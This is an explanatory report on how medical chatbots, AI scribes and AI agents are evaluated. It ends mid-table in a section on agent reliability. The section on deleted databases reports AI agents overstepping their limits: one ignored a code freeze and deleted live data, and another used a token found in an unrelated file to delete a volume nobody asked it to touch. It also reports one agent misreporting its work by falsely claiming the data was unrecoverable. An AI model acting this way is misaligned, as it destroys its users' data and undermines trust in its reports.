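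The transcripts show that information got lost in two places. First, many participants left important symptoms out of their messages, and the models often answered without asking for them. As a result, a model named a relevant condition in only about two-thirds of the conversations, though it could do so nearly every time when given the full scenario. Second, participants often failed to use what the model told them. Models tended to suggest several conditions, and people had trouble picking the right one. Each problem accounted for about half of the total loss.

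Small differences in wording also changed the model's advice. Two participants sent it similar messages about the symptoms of bleeding around the brain. One got advice to lie down in a dark room, and the other got advice to seek emergency care.

Doctors deal with the first problem by taking a history, which means asking the patient questions until they understand the case. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. For 66 of them, the diagnosis that doctors made from only the referral letter and the history matched their final diagnosis. A chatbot that doesn't ask questions loses most of the benefit of taking a history.

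*A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a 60-year-old who wanted to remove chloride from his diet and read in ChatGPT that bromide could replace it. Bromide can replace chloride in some chemical uses, but it is poisonous in large amounts. He ate sodium bromide instead of salt for three months, began hallucinating and spent three weeks in hospital. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, while the upper limit of the normal range is 7.3. ChatGPT might have prevented this by asking what he wanted the bromide for. When Illingworth put the same question to four chatbots in October 2026, none repeated the mistake, though he found that they left out important things.

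The Oxford results have two main weaknesses as evidence about chatbots today. The participants were acting out a written scenario, whereas someone who is really ill can notice new symptoms and has more reason to read carefully, though pain and fear may make that harder. The models date from 2024, and no one appears to have repeated the experiment with the models of late 2026.

*SymptomAI* (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 US users of the Fitbit app to one of five versions of a symptom-checking chatbot. Some versions were instructed to ask follow-up questions, while another let the user lead the conversation. The researchers expected at least one of the questioning versions to include the right diagnosis among its top five more often than the user-led version. Follow-up questions address the problem of people leaving out information, but not their failure to follow advice.

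### Measuring harm instead of correctness

Even a person who follows a chatbot's advice exactly can be harmed if the advice is bad or incomplete. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark to measure how often this could happen and how severe the harm would be. They started with 100 real cases in which a primary-care doctor wrote to a specialist for advice, ten from each of ten specialties, and changed details to protect the patients' identities.

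For these cases, the researchers listed 4,249 things a doctor might do, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Three doctors, at least two of them specialists, rated each one from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more means a doctor should do it, so leaving it out is a harmful *omission*. A rating of 3 or less means a doctor should not do it, so recommending it is a harmful *commission*. Leaving out an action rated 9 or recommending one rated 1 could do severe harm, but the researchers counted an error as severe only if all three doctors had agreed.

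In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced skin cancer had a dangerous reaction to an infusion of an immunotherapy drug and wanted to continue the treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose, talking to her oncologist and sending her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead more slowly, with drugs to dampen the reaction. Both answers are fluent and well organised, so a reader without medical training would have trouble seeing that the second is dangerous.

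The first version of the study tested 31 models. The worst made at least one severe error in 22.2% of cases, and the best in about 9%. A 2026 revision tested 20 language models and four specialised clinical tools, and added ten slightly altered copies of each case, for 1,100 tasks in total. Severe error rates ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%.

Most of the severe errors were omissions, 76.6% in the first version and over 80% in the revised one. Omissions made up only about half of all harmful errors in the first version. A typical example is failing to recommend a test that would have caught a serious disease. Readers are less likely to notice a missing recommendation than a strange one, because there is nothing in front of them to question.

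The revised version's main score takes severity into account, which GDPval's win rate does not. Mild, moderate and severe errors have weights of 1, 8 and 24. Suppose a case calls for three actions, and leaving them out would do severe, moderate and mild harm respectively. A model that recommends only the last two covers 67% of the actions, but only (8 + 1)/33, or 27%, once they are weighted. The final score is the harmonic mean of this figure (*R*) and the weighted share of the model's recommendations that were appropriate (*P*):

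Score = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

If everything the model recommended was appropriate, *P* is 100% and the score is 43%. Without the weights it would be 80%.

Other benchmarks were poor guides to a model's safety. In the first version, safety had a correlation of 0.61 with scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and 0.64 with scores on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. Squaring these correlations shows that each benchmark accounts for about 40% of the variation in safety between models. MedQA, the medical exam, had no significant correlation with safety.

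These error rates don't measure how often patients would be hurt. Each case was hard enough that a doctor sent it to a specialist, and everyday questions are usually easier. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that their automatic grader was strict and often counted an action as omitted when the model had implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor reading the answer might routinely add.

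The grading seems sound. The grader agreed with doctors about as closely as they agreed with each other (0.80 and 0.78, on a scale where 1 is perfect). AI judges can do much worse. *No-Harm-Jury* cites a study in which different models' scores for the same answers had an agreement of 0.04, close to none. Matching an answer to a list of specific actions is probably easier than giving it a general mark for quality.

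### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

For a patient at home, knowing how soon to see a doctor is often more important than knowing the name of the illness. Sorting patients by urgency is called *triage*. Sending someone to less urgent care than they need is *under-triage*, and sending them to more urgent care than they need is *over-triage*.

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot that can read a user's medical records. The first independent safety evaluation was published in *Nature Medicine* in February, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, tested the chatbot with 60 short case descriptions written by clinicians. They made 16 versions of each, changing details such as the patient's race and gender, and collected 960 responses.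 Three doctors independently decided how urgent each case was.

AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* reports that ChatGPT Health did well on cases of moderate urgency but under-triaged 52% of the emergencies and over-triaged 65% of the non-urgent cases. In Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies*, Ramaswamy said the tool handled textbook emergencies such as strokes well but struggled when the danger was less obvious. Medical Economics adds that the tool sometimes advised waiting even when its explanation included the warning signs.

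The 52% figure rests on very few cases. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined the released data and found that only four of the 60 descriptions were unambiguous emergencies. Two described a severe asthma attack and two described diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Each description had 16 versions, which produced 64 responses, and 33 of those rated the urgency too low. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33, so ChatGPT Health under-triaged 88% of the asthma cases and 16% of the ketoacidosis cases. The average of these two rates is weak evidence about emergencies in general.

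The original test also made the chatbot pick one of four letters, from A (stay at home) to D (go to the emergency department now), and didn't let it ask questions. To see how much this mattered, Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the basic version of all 60 cases to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and varied the format. On the four emergencies, they got these results:

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triaged |
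|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Like a patient's message | Letter | 21% |
| Like a patient's message | Free text | 50% |

Two language models converted each free-text answer into a letter, and this step explains much of the difference. Every free-text answer they marked as not urgent enough advised seeing a doctor the same day, which they scored as C (within 24 to 48 hours). For ketoacidosis without test results, the models being tested typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones immediately, and to go to the emergency department if the levels were high or they couldn't check. A doctor reviewed a sample of the answers and considered the two from these cases safe. The doctor also disagreed that the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences, had to go to the emergency department.

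The answer format doesn't always affect results in the same direction. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 of its free-text answers but in none of its 25 letter answers.

Given this criticism, nobody should quote 52% as the share of emergencies that chatbots miss. But the criticism doesn't show that ChatGPT Health is safe, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't access that product and tested other models. I am also cautious about counting conditional advice as a success.

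In 60% of the free-text answers, the advice depended on information the model didn't have, such as a glucose reading. A patient who checks and reports back will be fine, but the Oxford participants often missed the important part of a much simpler answer. Only a test with a second round of messages could show how many patients would check and report back.

The over-triage attracted less attention, but it can also do harm. Minor complaints are far more common than emergencies, so a chatbot that exaggerates them sends many people to appointments they don't need. As with the sepsis alarm, users may also learn to ignore its warnings.

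OpenAI has since reported improvements. In June 2026 it said that giving good health answers means recognising when more context is needed and helping people understand when to seek care (Digital Watch, *OpenAI highlights ChatGPT health improvements*). In July it began rolling out the health features to US users (OpenAI, *Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). The reported gains come from the company's own evaluations, so they don't show whether the asthma and ketoacidosis cases would now turn out differently.

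### Compared with doctors, search engines and no care

A chatbot that makes mistakes can still be better than what a person would otherwise have. Wu and colleagues included an imaginary adviser that always recommends doing nothing, and it made severe errors in 37% of cases, more than any of the AI systems. This counts in the chatbots' favour where specialists are scarce. But the researchers chose cases in which a specialist had something significant to recommend, which makes doing nothing look worse than it would for an ordinary cold.

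The best models also compare well with doctors. In the first version of NOHARM, ten internal medicine doctors answered 30 of the cases using ordinary references but no AI. The best model scored 9.7 percentage points higher than the doctors on safety, and the doctors outscored the weakest models by 19.2 points. On HealthBench Professional, physicians' answers scored 43.7 and GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, according to Wizwand's *Medical Question Answering on HealthBench Professional*, a page that collects benchmark results. Both comparisons use written cases, so the doctors couldn't examine or question patients.

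For the revised version, Wu and colleagues ran a randomised study of doctors working with AI. Each of 101 doctors wrote plans for six cases, two with conventional references, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. Access to AI significantly improved their scores. But many doctors hardly used it, and those who did sent an average of 1.8 messages per case. They often left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had made. Adding all of its recommendations to the doctors' plans would have produced higher scores than either the doctors or GPT-5.4 achieved. Medical training evidently doesn't prevent the loss of good advice that the Oxford team saw among the public, although the doctors, unlike the public, still did better with a chatbot than without.

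The evidence on patients is weaker. The Oxford study, through its control group, provides the most direct comparison with search engines, and it found no advantage for the chatbots of 2024. Cotte and colleagues got a more favourable result when they studied how people's plans changed after using an AI symptom checker and what care they then got. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment* (Xi, 2026) reports that the checker reduced uncertainty and led to more appropriate use of care. But a change in people's plans doesn't show that the checker helped them more than a search engine would have.

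In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), Google tested a chatbot with 98 patients at a clinic in Boston. The chatbot interviewed them up to five days before their appointments and gave each a list of possible diagnoses. The list matched the eventual diagnosis in more than half of cases, according to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that doctors watched every conversation live and never had to stop one for safety reasons, though they corrected or added to as many as six.

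By the rule used for driverless cars, the true rate of safety stops could still be as high as about 3% even though there were none in 98 conversations. The study also had no comparison group. Its patients all had a doctor watching and an appointment within days, so a bad answer had little chance to do damage. Someone asking a chatbot at home at night has neither safeguard. To find out whether chatbots help such people, researchers would have to randomly assign people with real symptoms to a chatbot or to their usual sources of advice, and count the missed emergencies and unnecessary visits in both groups.

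## Medical note-taking software and the Ontario audit

Doctors use *AI scribes*, which are built on language models, to draft notes for patients' records from the audio of consultations. The doctor is supposed to read, correct and sign each note, whereas someone who asks a chatbot for medical advice at home may have nobody to check the answer. Other staff later rely on the note when they prescribe drugs or plan treatment, so a mistake in it can do harm long after the appointment.

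### From conversation to note

A typical scribe works in three steps. Speech recognition turns the recording into a transcript. A language model then picks out what matters medically and summarises it. Finally, the scribe arranges the summary under template headings such as history, examination, diagnosis and plan.

Each step can add errors. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial scribes and found mistakes that probably came from all three steps. One scribe turned Cetraben, a skin moisturiser, into cetirizine, an antihistamine taken by mouth, most likely because the names sound alike. Another recorded that a doctor had fitted a thumb splint, when the doctor had suggested one and immediately changed the suggestion to a wrist brace. This scribe worked from a written transcript, so mishearing can't explain the error. Two of the scribes filled in the examination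 section after telephone calls. On one call the doctor said they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't, but the note still had an examination section describing the rash.

### Sentences nobody spoke

Speech recognition can also invent whole sentences. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) studied Whisper, a system OpenAI released in 2022. They ran 13,140 clips, each about a sentence long, through Whisper in April 2023 and again in May. The clips came from interviews with people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Invented text usually changes from one run to the next, so they looked for clips where the two transcripts differed and contained extra words, then checked those by hand.

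Whisper had added invented text to 187 clips, or 1.4%. In one clip, a speaker said someone had to call the fire department to rescue a father and a cat, and Whisper added a sentence about a "blood-soaked stroller". The researchers classed 38% of the invented passages as harmful. These included violence, made-up names or illnesses, and links to websites nobody had mentioned. The true number was probably higher, because this method misses invented passages that were the same both times.

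Pauses in speech seem to be part of the reason Whisper invents text. It did so in 1.7% of clips from people with aphasia, whose recordings were 41% silence or background noise, and in 1.2% of clips from people without aphasia, whose recordings were 15% silence or background noise. Medical consultations also have long pauses, for example while a doctor listens to a patient's chest.

The usual measure of speech recognition hides this problem. The *word error rate* compares a transcript with the words people really said:

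Word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words spoken

Suppose a system transcribes 100 clips of 15 words each and mishears 75 words, an error rate of 5%. If it also adds an invented 12-word sentence to one clip, the rate rises to 87/1,500, or 5.8%. A rival that mishears 90 words but invents nothing scores worse, at 6%. Yet most readers can tell that "orchestra violence" should be "orchestra violins", whereas they can't tell that an invented sentence is false just by reading it.

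The measure fails completely on recordings without speech, because the number of words spoken is zero. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which a later version of Whisper produced text for 40.3% of such recordings.

OpenAI had reduced the original problem by December 2023, when only 12 of the 187 clips still produced invented text. The same clips had produced it in 83% of runs that spring, so chance can't explain the drop. Products from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies invented no text when transcribing these clips, but the comparison favours them because the researchers had selected clips on which Whisper failed. The fault can also spread to other speech recognition models. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) points out that developers have trained some of them on Whisper's transcripts.

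### The Ontario tests

In April 2025 Supply Ontario, the Canadian province's purchasing agency, opened a list of 20 approved AI scribes that doctors and other health workers could buy. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (May 2026) examines how the agency chose them.

Vendors first had to declare that their products met certain requirements, including writing comprehensive notes. Supply Ontario then sent all of them the same two recordings of simulated consultations. The vendors ran the recordings through their scribes offline and sent back the notes, with a signed statement that nobody had edited them. Medical professionals compared the notes with the conversations and found errors from all 20 of the products that were later approved:

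- Nine invented content, such as a referral for therapy, an order for blood tests, or a statement that there were "no masses found".
- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
- Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, and six did so in both.

Supply Ontario didn't watch the vendors run their scribe software, so it couldn't know how many times they had run each recording. If a scribe makes a serious error in 30% of its notes and the vendor sends the best of three attempts, only 2.7% of the notes it sends will contain one (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). The audit contains no evidence that any vendor did this. But letting vendors run the software unobserved could only make the products look better than they were, and they still performed badly.

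However, two recordings are too few to estimate an error rate. Every product processed the same conversations, so a single unclear drug name could account for all twelve wrong drugs.

### Passing with no points for accuracy

Supply Ontario gave each product a score out of 530. The accuracy of the notes was worth 20 points, or about 4%.

| Criterion | Maximum | Average of the 20 approved |
|---|---|---|
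| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 |
| Privacy and legal controls, including 10 points for controlling bias | 130 | 89 |
| Security | 93 | 55 |
| Accepting the standard contract | 53 | 47 |
| Note templates and other clinical features | 47 | 43 |
| Ease of use, training and price | 28 | 23 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 12 |
| Total | 530 | 405 |

A product needed 371 points in total to pass, and no criterion had a minimum score. The average approved product had 393 points without its accuracy score, so it would have passed even with a zero for accuracy. A product could score zero on accuracy, security and bias and still reach 407 points.

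Presence in Ontario covered things like local partnerships and the location of the company's headquarters. A company that scored zero on it could get at most 530 − 159 = 371 points, exactly the pass mark. It would have failed if it had lost a single point anywhere else, however good its notes were.

The Auditor General made five recommendations about scribes, some with several parts. Supply Ontario rejected one part, saying that the mandatory requirements and scored criteria together already gave enough weight to the matters it covered.

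| Recommendation | Supply Ontario's reply |
|---|---|
| Give accuracy, bias, privacy and security more weight in future | Disagreed |
| Set a minimum score for each of them | Agreed |
| Adopt good practice from other places | Agreed |
| Make users confirm in the software that they have reviewed each note | Agreed, but will first work out with vendors whether it is feasible |
| Get independent security reports every year | Agreed, and has put this in current contracts |
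| Require evidence of tests for bias | Agreed |
| Require live demonstrations | Agreed, but promised only to "consider" them |

The mandatory requirements are a weak defence, because all 20 vendors had already declared that they met them when their products made these errors. But the refusal to change the weights may not matter much if the new minimum scores are high enough. If the minimum for accuracy had been 15 out of 20, at least some of the approved products would have failed, since their average was 12.

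### Replies from outside government

Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026) reports two objections from Will Falk, a consultant who has written about AI in Canadian health care. Falk said that the tests covered products from 2024, which newer and better ones have since replaced, and that every serious user assumes a clinician will review the notes. The first objection is a good reason not to treat the Ontario results as today's error rates, but the scoring could let a bad product through in any year. The strength of the second objection depends on how well doctors check the notes.

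In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run*, Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, two Ontario family doctors who use scribes, argue that press coverage focused on the wrong finding and that the bigger problem was Supply Ontario's willingness to take vendors at their word. Eleven of the 20 vendors supplied no independent security audit, and journalists later found that one approved vendor had used testimonials from doctors who didn't exist. Raza and Spithoff also note that doctors had been assured that approved scribes met provincial requirements. A doctor who believed this might reasonably have checked the notes less carefully.

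### A census of three newer scribes

Fox and colleagues collected their notes in June and August 2026, so the objection about old products applies less to their results. They used 142 consultations, of which 57 were British practice consultations between real doctors and actors, 45 were simulated American ones, and 40 were scripts they wrote themselves. One of the three scribes produced two notes for each consultation, which brought the total to 565 notes.

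The researchers used AI models to find the errors, in three stages:

1. Claude Opus 5 went through every note twelve times. In eleven of these passes it looked for one kind of mistake, such as a wrong dose, and in the twelfth it looked for anything else. It proposed 13,678 possible errors.
2. The same model dropped the ones it considered unimportant, which left 5,898.
3. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each compared every remaining candidate with the full note and transcript, under instructions to reject it if they could defensibly do so. A third model settled disagreements. Only 618 candidates survived.

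Of the 565 notes, 177 (31.3%, with a 95% interval of 27.0% to 35.6%) contained at least one confirmed error. Several passes often found the same mistake, so the 618 findings represent about 265 separate errors. Of the findings, 77% were graded critical, meaning that they could plausibly change a patient's treatment or safety. One note halved a dose of paracetamol. Another replaced ibuprofen with nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. In a chest-pain consultation, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and the scribe recorded an aspirin allergy, which could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

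Some of these errors might not happen in a clinic. The scribes had no patient records, so they sometimes made up a patient's name or sex, or turned "yesterday" into a specific date. Without these two kinds of error, the rate falls to 24.8%.

Two clinicians checked a sample of the findings and agreed with 32 out of 33. The researchers had mixed in 13 candidates that the AI reviewers had rejected, and the clinicians judged all of those to be real errors too. The AI reviewers may have been too strict, or clinicians may tend to agree with whatever they are asked to check.

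The lead author, Sebastian Fox, and some of his co-authors work at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI. Composo stands to gain if hospitals worry about untested scribes. However, the study used none of Composo's commercial products, and the researchers published all their instructions and findings. They did not name the scribes or publish the notes, so outsiders can't recheck the results for each product.

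### How the instruction changes the error rate

The researchers then measured how much their own method affected the result. They took 115 of the notes, with 1,295 candidate errors, and had Claude Opus 5 review them again under a lenient instruction to keep any error that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, even a minor or arguable one. The model, notes and transcripts stayed the same.

| Reviewer | Candidates confirmed | Notes with at least one error |
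|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model to settle disagreements, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The same scribes can therefore have errors in about a quarter of their notes or in nearly all of them, depending on the instruction. The difference is extreme for text under the wrong heading, where the strict reviewers confirmed 4.3% of candidate errors and the lenient one confirmed 88.5%. This is because a misplaced sentence is easy to excuse, but most people would still move it.

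Neither figure is the true error rate. The strict count favours mistakes that are easy to prove, so it isn't simply a count of the most dangerous ones. The strict reviewers confirmed 32% of wrong doses and other measurements, which they could check against the transcript, but only 6.1% of omissions, which required a judgement about what belonged in the note. If they had confirmed omissions as often as fabrications, the search for omissions would have yielded about 315 confirmed cases instead of 78. In a quarter of the rejected omissions that the researchers examined, the missing fact was elsewhere in the note, where a hurried reader might not find it.

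This makes published error rates hard to compare. Omissions made up 23% of the errors in this census but 54% to 86% in earlier audits, which used human reviewers with their own standards. When Fox and colleagues instead counted the share of notes with an omission, as one earlier study had, the two results were close, at 15.4% and 18%. In another study they cite, a vendor's research team cut the share of its notes counted as faulty from 35.2% to 9.1% by accepting clinically reasonable inferences as correct.

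The census has no notes written by doctors, so it can't show whether scribes' notes are worse than the notes they replace. Fox and colleagues cite two studies that made this comparison. In one, thirty raters who didn't know who had written each note scored eleven scribes below human note-takers on every aspect of quality. In the other, a vendor found invented content in 31% of its scribe's notes and 20% of doctors' notes.

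### The doctor's signature

A doctor checking the software's notes has one advantage over a police officer checking a face recognition match, because she was in the room and can compare the notes with what she remembers the patient saying. But her memory will have faded if she signs the notes at the end of the day. She is also more likely to notice a strange drug name than a missing symptom, just as omissions in chatbots' advice are hard to notice.

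Even a fairly careful doctor would miss some errors. Suppose she signs 30 notes a day and 31% contain a confirmed error, as in the census. If she corrects 80% of the faulty notes, about two faulty notes a day still go into patients' records.

Nobody seems to have measured how often clinicians catch errors in AI-written notes in everyday practice. Fox and colleagues didn't, but they cite a vendor's study in which clinicians working without help found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes and an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. If the automated reviewer was right, the clinicians missed about three-quarters of the faulty notes, but it may have been applying a stricter standard.

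Some errors remain in notes after clinicians sign them. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports cases collected by Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog. One patient was wrongly told that they had demyelination, a kind of nerve damage found in multiple sclerosis. The test result was "null demyelination", but the scribe had left out "null". Another summary recorded a doctor telling a patient to keep taking Prozac, which that doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. Patients often spotted the errors themselves, so those who never read their records wouldn't have found any.

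Automated checks can help with some errors. In tests by Fox and colleagues, AI models were good at detecting added or altered content but close to chance at detecting missing content. The most sensitive method caught only 37% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6% of good notes.

The Auditor General's proposed confirmation step would at least remind doctors to check, but a click doesn't prove that anyone read the note. To find out whether review works, researchers could plant errors in notes and count how many of them doctors correct when working at their normal speed. Until then, Fox and colleagues suggest that doctors closely read a few parts of each note: allergies and medicines, examinations, the patient's identity, the diagnosis, and plans recorded as already carried out.

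### What doctors gain

The Ontario Medical Association's *Less typing, more focus on patient care* (2026) says AI scribes reduce the time doctors spend on administrative work, and the C.D. Howe Institute's *AI Scribes Demonstrate Healthcare AI’s Potential, but Fragmentation Risks Canada’s Commercialization Opportunity* (2026) describes strong demand and measurable benefits. Paul Forman, a family doctor in Markham, Ontario, told Canadian Healthcare Technology that scribes reduce stress and burnout, but that doctors must still check the scribes' work. According to Falk, 28% of Canadian physicians use a scribe, and three-quarters of those use it daily.

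Researchers have measured how AI scribes affect doctors more thoroughly than how they affect records. A randomised trial of two scribes, cited by Fox and colleagues, covered 48,349 visits with a scribe and measured doctors' experience, but its only data on errors came from a survey. In *Patients should say no to AI “scribes” in Canadian health care*, Pettigrew and Longhurst (2026) acknowledge that promoters point to less burnout, but argue that the risks are significant enough for patients to refuse.

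Checking the notes takes up some of the time the software saves, as with the office tasks in GDPval. A benefit measured among doctors who barely check their notes would therefore be larger than a clinic could expect when its doctors check carefully.

### British rules

Britain tightened its rules on AI scribes, then relaxed them. NHS England first published its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* (2025) in April that year. According to the Auditor General of Ontario, who held it up as an example, the guidance instructed health organisations to use only scribes registered as Class I medical devices. The NHS's *Latest news* page records that NHS England set the same condition in October, when it invited suppliers to join a national registry.

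On 29 July 2026, the MHRA, the UK's medicines and devices regulator, published *Ambient voice technology-enabled products*. Under this guidance, a scribe that only transcribes or summarises a conversation for a clinician to review is not a medical device. The same software is a medical device if its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis", and so is a scribe that orders tests without a clinician's approval. Because the rule depends on what the maker intends the product to do, a scribe that invents a diagnosis by mistake doesn't become a medical device, although the regulator expects makers to reduce such risks in the design.

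The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* calls this a departure from the earlier NHS requirement. In BMJ Group's *AI scribes*, doctors and patient advocates object that the decision relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have no training to assess. These critics are right that more now depends on the doctor, but the old requirement was weaker than it sounds, because only devices in Class IIa and above need certification from an outside body.

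NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter sent to hospital trusts and other health bodies the same day, confirms that users must review and approve what a scribe writes. It also tells boards to train staff, to consider the risk that people trust the software too much, and to make sure their contracts give them the right to monitor a scribe's performance. This includes monitoring when the supplier updates the AI model, which is important because an update can make earlier test results out of date.

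Fox and colleagues report that NHS England also requires organisations to get the supplier's rate of errors and omissions, and to keep auditing their own notes. Given their experiment with instructions, a supplier's rate means little unless the hospital knows how the supplier counted. A hospital could instead test competing scribes on its own consultations, using the same method for each. An evaluation by an Oxford NHS trust found that accuracy depended more on the type of clinical work than on which of four products people used, which is another reason to test locally. The AI models in the census cost about $530 to run, or less than a dollar per note. A sample of 115 notes would cost less, but its margin of error would be about eight percentage points either way, too wide to distinguish two scribes whose true rates differ by ten points.

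## AI agents, succeeding once and succeeding every time

An *agent* is an AI system that takes actions through software tools. It may delete a file or refund a customer before anyone has looked at its work, whereas a doctor can correct an AI scribe's note before signing it. Testers therefore need to know how often an agent completes a task, whether it would complete the same task again, and how much damage it does when it fails.

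### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, an online community for software companies, was building an app with a coding agent from the company Replit. After nine days the agent deleted the app's *production database*, which held its live data. That included records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies, according to SaaStr.

Lemkin had told the agent not to change anything, a rule that Fortune (2025) calls a "code and action freeze". SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. But the freeze existed only in the instructions. Replit used a single database for development and live data, which Lemkin's team hadn't realised, so the agent had full access to the live records. When some of its queries came back empty, it ran commands that destroyed the live records. It then falsely reported that nobody could restore the data, which SaaStr later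 recovered. The agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so it may have made the claim up. Replit has since separated the development and live databases and added a mode in which the agent can only plan. SaaStr still doubts that users can truly enforce a freeze.

In April 2026 an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for bookings and payments. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups stored with the database. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, identifies the agent in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* as the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in the *staging environment*, a separate copy of the system for testing. When its login details didn't match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which held the live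 data. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, and it had standing instructions never to guess.

The agent could do this because it had found an API token, a kind of password for programs, in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses without knowing it could also delete data. Railway, the company hosting the database, carried out the command without asking for confirmation.

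Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms most of this. The token had the widest access possible, far more than its purpose required. Deletions through this route took effect immediately, while Railway's website delayed them by 48 hours. Crane says that Railway offered no way to limit a token's access. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed but that the option wasn't obvious to someone creating a token.

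PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent a Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records and emails. Railway later recovered the data (also reported in Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Railway now delays every deletion by 48 hours, however it is requested.

A test that measured only how many tasks these agents completed could have missed both problems. An agent that fails 1% of its tasks by misnaming a folder gets the same 99% score as one that fails 1% by deleting a database. A test environment is also unlikely to contain a forgotten token with access to everything. And if an agent does something destructive in only a few runs out of a hundred, a tester who tries each task once probably won't see it.

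### One success or every success

Testers who run a task several times can report two very different figures. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds. *Pass^k*, read as "pass hat k", is the chance that all *k* succeed. If an agent completes a task with probability *p*, and the runs are independent:

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

pass^*k* = *p*^*k*

With *p* at 90% and five runs, pass@5 is 99.999% and pass^5 is 59%.

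Pass@k suits a programmer who can generate five drafts, test them all and keep one that works. An agent handling a customer's refund gets only one attempt, and the company needs it to succeed for every customer. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced pass^k for this reason. The benchmark tests agents on customer service for a simulated shop and airline, with a second language model playing the customer. The agent passes if it leaves the database exactly as it should be.

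Both figures are averages over many tasks, so they depend on how an agent's failures are spread across those tasks, as HELM's worst-case scores do. An agent that always fails the same tenth of its tasks and succeeds at the rest has a pass^5 of 90%, while one with a 90% chance of success on every task has a pass^5 of 59%. The first agent's owner can give the tasks it fails to a person, but the second agent could fail at any task, so none is safe to leave to it.

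Testers don't know *p*, so they run each task *n* times, count the *c* successes, and work out what share of all possible groups of *k* runs contains only successes:

pass^*k* = average over tasks of C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. If an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 runs, 20 of the 56 possible groups of three runs contain only successes, or 36%. Cubing the observed 75% success rate would give 42%, but that method tends to overestimate the chance that three runs all succeed.

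Even for strong models, there is a large gap between the share of tasks they complete once and the share they complete every time. *E-Bench* (2026) ran 11 models three times each on tasks that require exact changes to a product's data, with no partial credit.

| | Average success | At least one success in three | Three successes in three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 73.8% | 87.6% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | over 66% | 83.0% | 57.6% |

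Kimi-K3 therefore got different results on different runs for 29% of the tasks. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have passed only about 40% of them three times in a row (0.738 cubed). So its failures were partly concentrated in particular tasks, and it failed 12% of all the tasks every time.

*SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts the customer-service test to Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^k by the ordinary success rate to separate reliability from skill. An agent that always gets the same result on the same task scores 1. By this measure Kimi-K3 would score 0.80 on E-Bench.

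### Four dimensions of reliability

Pass^k doesn't measure how well an agent handles reworded requests or broken tools, or how serious its failures are. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve metrics that cover these gaps. The Princeton researchers looked at how industries such as aviation and nuclear power judge reliability, and found the same four concerns in all of them.

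| Dimension | Question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
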